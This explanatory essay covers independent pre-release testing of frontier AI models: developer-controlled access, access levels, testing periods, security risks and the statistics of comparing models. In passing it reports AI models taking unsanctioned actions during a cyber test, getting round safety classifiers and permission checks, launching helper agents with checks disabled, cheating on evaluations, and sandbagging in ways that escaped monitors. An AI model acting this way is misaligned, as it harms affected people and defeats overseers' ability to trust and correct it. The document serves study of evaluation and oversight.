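# Independent testing of frontier AI models when developers control who may test them

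## Why it matters who is allowed to test a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies usually decide which third-party evaluators (outside organisations, some private and some governmental) may test a new model, which version the evaluators get, how long they have it and what they may publish. Anyone who wants to know whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor, easier to misuse or worse behaved therefore depends largely on evidence that the developer produced or allowed someone else to produce.

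The UK government set up one of the best-known evaluators, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI can test models before release because developers agree to it, and in September 2026 one developer did not hand over its model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that it supplies only to organisations it has vetted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had not tested it. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) drew on a Financial Times report and called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI had previously tested an earlier Mythos model in simulated network attacks, The Decoder reported. Weeks before the launch,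 AISI also disclosed that Mythos 5, the immediate predecessor, had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during a cyber test.

Anthropic and the British government said little in public. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the company gave no reason for leaving AISI out and did not connect the decision with the earlier findings. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), neither side disclosed whether British researchers would get the model later. Most of the other information is hearsay. Unnamed sources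 described concern in Whitehall and inside the institute to the Financial Times, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

US-only distribution is not a fully convincing explanation. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected US organisations after a US government review, yet AISI tested it. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic was retaliating against the institute for its findings. On 23 October the two published parallel investigations of the incident, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and a companion report by AISI (2026), and such coordination would be unusual if they were feuding.

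A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models concerned as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company would comment. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, but it is unclear whether OpenAI did too.

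The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy already covered Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Anthropic's line about working with the US government seems to be a polite reference to it. This account doesn't fit well with Jones's report that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI itself puts in its "critical" class for cybersecurity, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Either US testers had already finished with Astra, or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested. The White House explanation is the most likely one available, but nobody has confirmed it for Mythos 5.1.

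On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access. He said the UK had worked closely with the US to secure this, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the reversal (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but when asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Only the British side seems to have described the arrangement in public.

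There appears to be no public sign that AISI has since received Mythos 5.1. It has very probably received Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed that model's system card, the developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. The review follows the card's section numbers, and one of its headings is "UK AISI Testing". The review appeared two days after the launch, so AISI almost certainly did the testing beforehand. The heading does not show how long AISI had the model or on what terms.

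### When the developer's government decides

The September request had precedents. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated versions of its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The same month, temporary export controls cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites CNBC's sources as saying that the government now approves which organisations may join the partner programmes through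 which Anthropic and OpenAI provide restricted models. The White House calls participation voluntary, which the sources dispute.

There is a real argument for testing at home first, because a model that can break into software endangers anyone who has not yet patched, and a government will want to patch its own systems before the model is shared abroad. A delay of some weeks may be enough for that, but it can also take up a foreign tester's entire pre-release window, when, as Ticong notes, the developer can still change the safeguards before launch. A tester who starts after launch can still find faults, but people will already be using the product.

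Readers of test results cannot tell a developer's refusal from a government's request, because in both cases no result appears and nobody explains why. A missing AISI evaluation is therefore weak evidence about the model. Even if the developer had nothing to hide, testing might still have found problems.

### From training to release: Mythos and Fable

What AISI missed depends on what Anthropic makes and sells. A language model is a vast collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, training started with public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Post-training then turned the raw text predictor into an assistant that behaves more or less as the company wants. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints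 (Anthropic writes "snapshots"), and an early checkpoint may behave differently from the final one. Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which lets testers find out what the model could do if it never refused.

Safeguards come in layers. Post-training teaches the model to refuse some requests. In its consumer app, the company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. Separate programs called classifiers check requests or answers and either block what they flag or hand it to an older, less capable fallback model.

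Adding a system prompt can change a test result substantially. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1, the public version of the model, a large set of harmful requests in seven languages. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time without a system prompt and 99.53% of the time in the consumer app, with the system prompt in place. The share of harmful answers thus fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, although the weights were the same and neither test included the production classifiers. A tester who reports the model's rate of harmful answers therefore has to specify which setup was tested.

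Claude Mythos and Claude Fable differ only in their safeguards and in who can use them. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its capabilities had jumped so far, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In June it launched a pair, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also have identical weights. Anthropic kept the arrangement for 5.2, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos.

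The arrangement makes Fable nearly useless for measuring hacking ability. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests it tried, so Fable 5.1 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, and the system card gives no separate cyber capability results for it. AISI could have tested the public Fable 5.1 in September like any other customer, but the results would have measured the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, an older model.

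"Test" here usually means an evaluation, which consists of a set of tasks, the conditions under which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the results. In one example from the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser, with five attempts at each. The model had to turn a crash into a working exploit, an attack that makes the program run code it should not. A working exploit scored 1, partial control 0.5 and no progress 0. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%. Anthropic left out the browser's process sandbox and other outer defences, so 98% is not the model's chance of breaking into Firefox in normal use.

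### Three routes to evidence

Most of what anyone knows about Mythos 5.1 comes from its developer, Anthropic, which ran the majority of the evaluations in-house. In-house testing has some advantages that no outsider can match. Anthropic's staff can compare checkpoints, switch off any safeguard and watch the model at work on real tasks. By monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes launched helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Outside testers would struggle to see anything so rare. 10a Labs, one of the firms that Anthropic contracted to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, ran about 6,700 prompts. If a behaviour appeared in exactly 0.01% of responses, a test of that size would find 0.67 cases on average and would have about a 51% chance of finding none. The weakness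 of in-house testing is that the company selling the model also designs and grades many of the tests and chooses which results to publish.

**Negotiated access** is access that a developer grants to a chosen tester on agreed terms, often before release. How much the tester can learn depends on those terms. METR, an outside evaluator that studies how far AI can automate AI research, had Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR based its assessment mainly on this information and its knowledge of earlier models, and ran a few tests of its own. Government researchers had more extensive access in 2025. By Anthropic's account, which Ticong summarises, they received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations, early safeguards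 and classifier data, and the company changed its defences in response to their findings.

Public access lets anyone with an account test the version on sale, with its safeguards on, and the developer does not choose the testers. This is unilateral testing, which one party runs without another's cooperation (a developer's testing of its own model is also unilateral). Testing through public access can start only after release and is limited to the public product, in this case Fable.

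The parties also want different things from a test, so a test that is useful to one can be of little use to another. A developer has to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the thresholds in its own risk policy. It concluded that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one, and it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Governments are concerned with their own exposure. The White House wanted US systems secure first, and AISI describes its job as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks. METR was collecting evidence on AI research ability and stated that it was not verifying whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its policies. Customers mostly want to know whether the version on sale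 is better than the one it replaces, and whether it will go wrong on their work.

### Capability, vulnerability and propensity

Whether a new model is "safer" than the last depends on its capability, vulnerability and propensity, which require different tests. Capability is what a competent user can get a model to do. To measure it, a tester switches the safeguards off and tries hard to get the model to do the task. Vulnerability is how easily someone can make the safeguards fail, so the tester leaves them on and attacks them. Propensity is how often a model does something of its own accord in a given setting. Pushing the model towards the behaviour would spoil this measurement, and the tester needs many runs because the behaviour may be rare.

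Anthropic's results for its Mythos and Fable models show that capability, vulnerability and propensity don't always change together. Capability rose, with working Firefox exploits increasing from 221 out of 250 for Mythos 5 to 245 for Mythos 5.1. Vulnerability stayed about the same, as Fable 5.1 was "comparably robust" to Fable 5 against an automated attacker. Propensity improved, as Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Nobody could have inferred the vulnerability and propensity results from the capability result. Risk can still rise when vulnerability stays the same, because an attacker who gets past the same safeguard now reaches a more capable model.

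The results also depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. Compared with Claude Opus 5, which came between the two, Mythos 5.1 gained far more in exploits (from 131 to 245) and did slightly worse on the audit.

Anthropic reached all of these verdicts itself, and without access to Mythos, AISI could have checked only some of them in September. It could have tested vulnerability reasonably well, because the safeguards in question are on Fable. It could have learned almost nothing about cyber capability, because on most interfaces Fable passes flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. It could have partly checked propensity. Fable shares its weights with Mythos, so its everyday conduct is evidence about both. But AISI had caught Mythos 5 overstepping during cyber work, and the same fallback would have kept it from seeing how Fable handles most such work. For evidence on whether Mythos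 5.1 would overstep in the same way, the public had Anthropic's own simulations, in which Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 did so less often than Mythos 5.

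## Kinds of access and the claims each can support

When a developer announces that an outside organisation tested its model, readers still lack most of what they need to know about the test. The tester may have had an early checkpoint or the final one, with the safeguards on or off, for three days or three weeks. Developers can give extensive access in one of these respects while restricting it in another.

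The access a tester needs depends on what they want to claim. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if the tester had a poor version and little time. A failure is much harder to interpret, because a capable model may have refused, run out of computing budget, lacked a tool or held back on purpose. Deeper access is valuable mostly because it lets testers rule out these explanations.

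### The components of access

A test result applies to the checkpoint it came from, and testers don't always know which checkpoint they have. In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on the 7th. On the 11th OpenAI told METR that the second one was final. The next day it said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on the 14th, so any valid results in that draft came from two or three days of work. An early checkpoint can still show that a dangerous ability emerged during training. Reassuring results from one are less useful, because the released version may be more capable.

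Testers who attack a model's safeguards need a version with suitable safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, suggests that these safeguards be "representative". This is hard to achieve while the defences are still changing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The evidence that the fix works therefore comes from OpenAI and from attackers it recruited.

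Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. Testers who can read it can often tell whether a model failed, refused or sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not sandbagging, and also exposed many cases of cheating. With Codex-Max, METR could examine only 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and found no sandbagging in them. Even if the review would have caught every case, the model could still sandbag in up to 3.6% of similar runs, at 95% confidence. But the AI monitor that METR used on 51 of the transcripts had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial.

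Visible reasoning may also be getting less useful. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than its predecessor's. In adversarial tests, Astra could also deliberately underperform in ways that escaped monitors built to detect it.

A tester with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, sometimes along with its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. Even a partial view can save a great deal of work if it includes the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before writing one. If a model gives a particular short answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who can only collect answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while a tester who can read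 the probabilities can calculate the rate from a single query. White-box testers can also search the model's internal activity for signs of lying, or for abilities that never appear in its answers. Without that access, a backdoor (a planted trigger that changes the model's behaviour) can go unnoticed unless someone happens to type the trigger.

Permission to fine-tune the model, or train it further, also helps testers find hidden abilities. Safety training may have taught a model not to display something it can still do, and a little fine-tuning on suitable examples can bring the ability back. If the model still fails, the claim that it lacks the ability is much better supported. Without fine-tuning, the tester knows only that the prompts and tools they tried didn't work. Access to a helpful-only version partly makes up for this, but it helps less when a model deliberately underperforms.

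A tester can learn from documents and staff what the model itself doesn't reveal. When METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about Codex-Max, OpenAI assured it that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and that METR had received any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. They still let METR say not only that it had failed to get more out of the model, but also that OpenAI apparently knew of no way to do so.

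Computing budget is easy to overlook. METR allowed Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt at a task, its highest allowance until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million, which is good evidence that the budget was not limiting the model's performance. If all 385 runs on METR's two main task suites had used the full allowance, the test would have consumed about 12.3 billion tokens. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic provide it with access and tokens, and METR accepts no payment for the work. A tester with an ordinary customer account would have to pay for the tokens and might reach the query limit before using that many.

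Good access does not guarantee a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails), the raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR excluded those attempts. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied largely on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Access to the model's internals probably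 wouldn't have helped much, because METR needed tasks that the model could not cheat on.

### The access levels of January 2026

Developers and testers have no agreed way to describe these arrangements. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that separates model access, information about the model, and time, then combines them into Access Levels 1 to 3.

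Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with what Charnock and colleagues call minimal information. Before release, testers can query several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's reasoning and switch off the classifiers. They learn the system prompt, the broad topics covered in training, how the safety filters work and how well they perform. However, they receive only assertions about the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues consider this enough for basic assurance about a minor update or a low-risk model, and expect it to expose mainly obvious faults.

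AL2 adds grey-box access. Testers can fine-tune the model, control how it selects tokens, read the token probabilities and see how the classifiers respond to each prompt. The developer also describes its test methods in detail. This level suits a model significantly more capable than the last one, and according to the paper, developers could offer it today without significant security risk.

AL3 is full white-box access. Testers can inspect and alter the model's internal activity and examine the classifiers separately from the model. They also get a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for large jumps in capability, when the release decision depends on the results. They allow at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3.

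The levels are partly an attempt to interpret European rules. Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, are expected to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this in practical terms. It mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match with AL1, AL2 and AL3. They interpret AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires. This interpretation is not a regulator's, and they concede that the Code leaves room for disagreement. Because "best practice" refers to what developers already accept, the standard could stay low if developers collectively offer little access.

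The labels are already being used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues included the raw reasoning and the system prompt in AL1, but Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, who adopted the labels four months later in a report on the security of third-party access, placed both in AL2. A developer that promises "AL1 access" could therefore mean either definition, so listing the components would be safer.

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

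Well before these levels existed, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits may need white-box access as well as information about the model's design and training. According to the summary of their argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions bias which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer, because they don't know how the developer built it. Charnock and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' paper for the claim that black-box methods had proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

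Black-box access has become more informative since then. Testers can now sometimes read a model's reasoning, which gives them some evidence about why it answered as it did. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let AISI and CAISI work with their classifiers and told them about known weaknesses in their safeguards. Information from inside the companies has improved even more. For a report published in 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report March* (2026).

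White-box access has changed much less. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried it on a closed frontier model, and the evidence for its usefulness came from models with public weights. So the 2024 argument has been neither refuted nor properly tested on the most important models, the closed frontier ones.

METR now has a somewhat different worry, that a model may appear to behave well because it has learned to evade its developer's monitoring. It found some open misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, including cheating and concealment, but took some comfort that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. If a later model shows much less misbehaviour, METR argues that a conventional pre-release test cannot establish whether the model has improved or is evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. White-box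 access to the weights alone would not provide that.

### How long testers get

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published testing periods up to April 2026 and spot-checked the results. The dates for Codex-Max match METR's own log, and the figure for Mythos 5.1 is the ten business days METR had with that model. Where the sources give only dates, the last column counts weekdays, including the start and end dates.

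| Model | Tester | Recorded period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3–9 September 2024 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July–1 August 2025 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4–14 November 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | early 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2–9 April 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 2026 | 10 |

None of these periods is known to have reached 20 working days. The closest is METR's "three weeks" on GPT-5, counted from its first checkpoint to its preliminary results. If METR kept its access until the day before the release on 7 August, it had exactly 20 working days, but miclchen could not establish whether it did. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, split its eight calendar days between two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Some earlier exercises lasted longer. Testers recruited by OpenAI started working on snapshots of GPT-4o in early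 March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, although OpenAI did not state how long each person had access. The list is incomplete because many developers never publish the length of a test, and METR did not give the length of its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A few days are enough to run existing tests, and AISI found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert testing. But Charnock and colleagues point out that in three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had too little time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment at that stage.

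METR's assessment of Codex-Max had some smaller limitations. METR wanted to know whether the model would do better with OpenAI's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, than with METR's. Its preliminary finding was that the model would not, but METR could not finish a like-for-like comparison during the assessment. METR also analysed only a small sample of the reasoning from its main tests, and hoped to analyse all of it in future.

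Deeper access can partly make up for a short test period. Token probabilities reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Extra documents help less, because a tester in a hurry may not have time to read them. Long test periods tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the tested version no longer resembles the one on sale. This is a reason to give testers a day or two with the final checkpoint at the end, rather than to shorten the whole test.

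### The security cost of deeper access

A tester with deep access is a target for theft. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In one, in March 2026, an attacker took an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, from a server that a METR researcher had set up. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of free credits that a developer had given METR. The key worked only for public models. METR was slow to notice, partly because its staff were used to seeing strange rate-limit errors in pre-release testing, and partly because METR wasn't paying for the tokens and so had no natural spending limit.

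The second incident came closer to sensitive material. In May METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made it possible to reach an unpublished database that mistakenly contained some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive data in either incident, but a developer could still reasonably ask about such incidents before handing over an unreleased model.

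In a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which security risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. It covers ordinary queries, as well as access to the model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it.

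Ordinary queries carry a high risk of jailbreaks and a medium risk of model theft, since someone can train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. Permission to read the model's internals raises the risk of theft to high. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Stolen or unexpired credentials make most of these risks worse.

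The ratings are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how strict access rules become. Many of the incidents in the report didn't involve evaluators. In the closest case, Meta gave approved researchers the LLaMA weights themselves in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The matrix is useful for deciding which protections an arrangement needs, but it doesn't show how often evaluators leak.

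Testers can study a model's internals without possessing the weights. Charnock and colleagues propose that testers work through an interface to the developer's servers or at the developer's offices. Hurel and colleagues add secure enclaves (sealed computing environments), systems that block exports, session logs, personnel screening and credentials that expire automatically. They also suggest contractual duties to destroy data and report breaches. One drawback is that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and another is that developers may lack the staff to set up such systems.

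The RUSI scheme makes the developer responsible for every technical control, so a developer that refuses deeper access on security grounds is often describing a problem it could reduce itself. Evaluators also need to maintain good security, as the theft of METR's key shows. METR now keeps its public applications separate from its internal systems, reviews anything a researcher wants to put online, and has hired a security lead. Security concerns justify caution about white-box access and fine-tuning, but they are a weak reason to give a vetted tester three days instead of twenty. The risk usually comes from what the tester can reach, although long-lived credentials add some.

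### The least access each claim needs

Comparing a model with its predecessor also requires access to both under the same conditions. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some written by human attackers and others drawn from real use. An outsider could compare the two models on similar requests, but would need OpenAI's test set to check this result. Even then the conclusion would be limited, because an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", as OpenAI cautions in a clarification added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September.

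The table gives the least access that would make each claim reasonable.

| Claim | Least access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "It can do X" | Black-box access to any version that succeeds, including the public one | Whether the released version will do it for an ordinary user |
| "It cannot do X" | The final checkpoint with safeguards off, visible reasoning, the best known tools, a large token budget and about 20 business days; fine-tuning if the model may be hiding the ability | Whether a better technique would succeed |
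| "The safeguards hold" | The exact launch configuration, including classifiers, with time to attack again after each fix | Attacks that nobody tried |
| "It behaves better than its predecessor" | Both models in the same setup, many runs and visible reasoning | Very rare behaviour, and whether the model recognised the test |
| "The developer's score is right" | A near-identical version, with the original prompts, tools and scoring rules | Whether the test measures the right thing |

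## Testing whether a new model is more capable than the last

Testers find out whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor by giving both models the same tasks under the same conditions. In July 2026 AISI used this method to compare closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

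Testers have to give both models the same tasks because newer models don't improve at everything. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. If each model got different tasks, a tester could easily mistake an easier set for progress.

The number of attempts matters most when the tester counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. Giving the new model ten attempts and the old one five would make the new one look better even if the two were identical. Average success rates don't have this bias, although they are less precise when there are fewer attempts.

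Tools are harder to equalise. Running both models in the same scaffold isolates the effect of the model itself, but a scaffold tuned for last year's model may hold the new one back. A tester can instead look for the best scaffold for each model, which comes closer to measuring what a determined user could achieve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks progress with a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI accepts that this understates what the newest models can do so that it can compare results over time.

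Testers also need the safeguards off on both models, because refusals are scored as failures. Suppose two models could each solve 80% of the tasks, but one refuses a quarter of them at random. That model would score 60% and look weaker than it is. Having an older model answer some of the prompts instead can distort the score in a similar way.

### What successes and failures prove

A single success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better prompts or tools, more time or a larger computing budget. Using these to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. Testers can't be sure they have tried everything, so a measured capability is a lower bound on the real one.

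A capable model can fail through bad luck or poor elicitation, and more attempts help only with bad luck. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 straight failures, that limit would fall to about 3%. But if the scaffold lacks a tool the model needs, the model will keep failing however many attempts it gets. AISI warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks, and that bugs in a test sometimes stop a model from solving a task it otherwise could. Its researchers therefore increasingly read transcripts as well as counting passes.

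Uneven effort by testers can distort comparisons between models. If a tester spent three days improving the setup for the old model and three weeks on the new one, some of the gap between their scores will come from the extra work. Uneven effort can also favor the old model, when a tester has known it for months and gets the new one for a week.

Successes need checking too, because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Such a success shows that the model can find flaws in a test environment, but not that it can do the task. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a tester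 who changes the prompts between two models may also change the number of false successes.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* shows how much a small number of runs can establish. It covers two sorts of task. In the shorter ones, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

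These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. Both models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

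Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, which shows that it can take over this network without human help. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten, but the difference in success rates could be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good. In that case, the three successes would be scattered at random among the 20 attempts, and the chance that all three would be Mythos Preview's is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 0.105. They would be just as likely to all be Opus 4.6's, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or about 0.21. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

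If each model gets ten attempts and the older one never succeeds, the new model needs at least five successes for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A model with a true success rate of 30% would get that many only about 15% of the time, so a test of this size will usually miss even a large improvement. Doubling the number of attempts would help a lot. With 20 attempts each, a 30% success rate against zero (six successes against none) gives a p-value of about 0.02.

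In AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts at the same budget and never finished. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts, while GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 together finished 0 of 20, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03. This is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the two older models combined, but weaker evidence that it did better than Opus 4.6 in particular.

The step counts also measure how far the failed attempts got. Opus 4.6 never took over the network, but it got halfway there on average, so comparing only completed runs (30% against zero) makes it look weaker than it was. Most of Mythos Preview's six-step lead in the averages comes from its three complete runs, so that part of the lead isn't evidence independent of the completion rate. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or just under 18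 each. When it didn't finish, Mythos Preview averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6.

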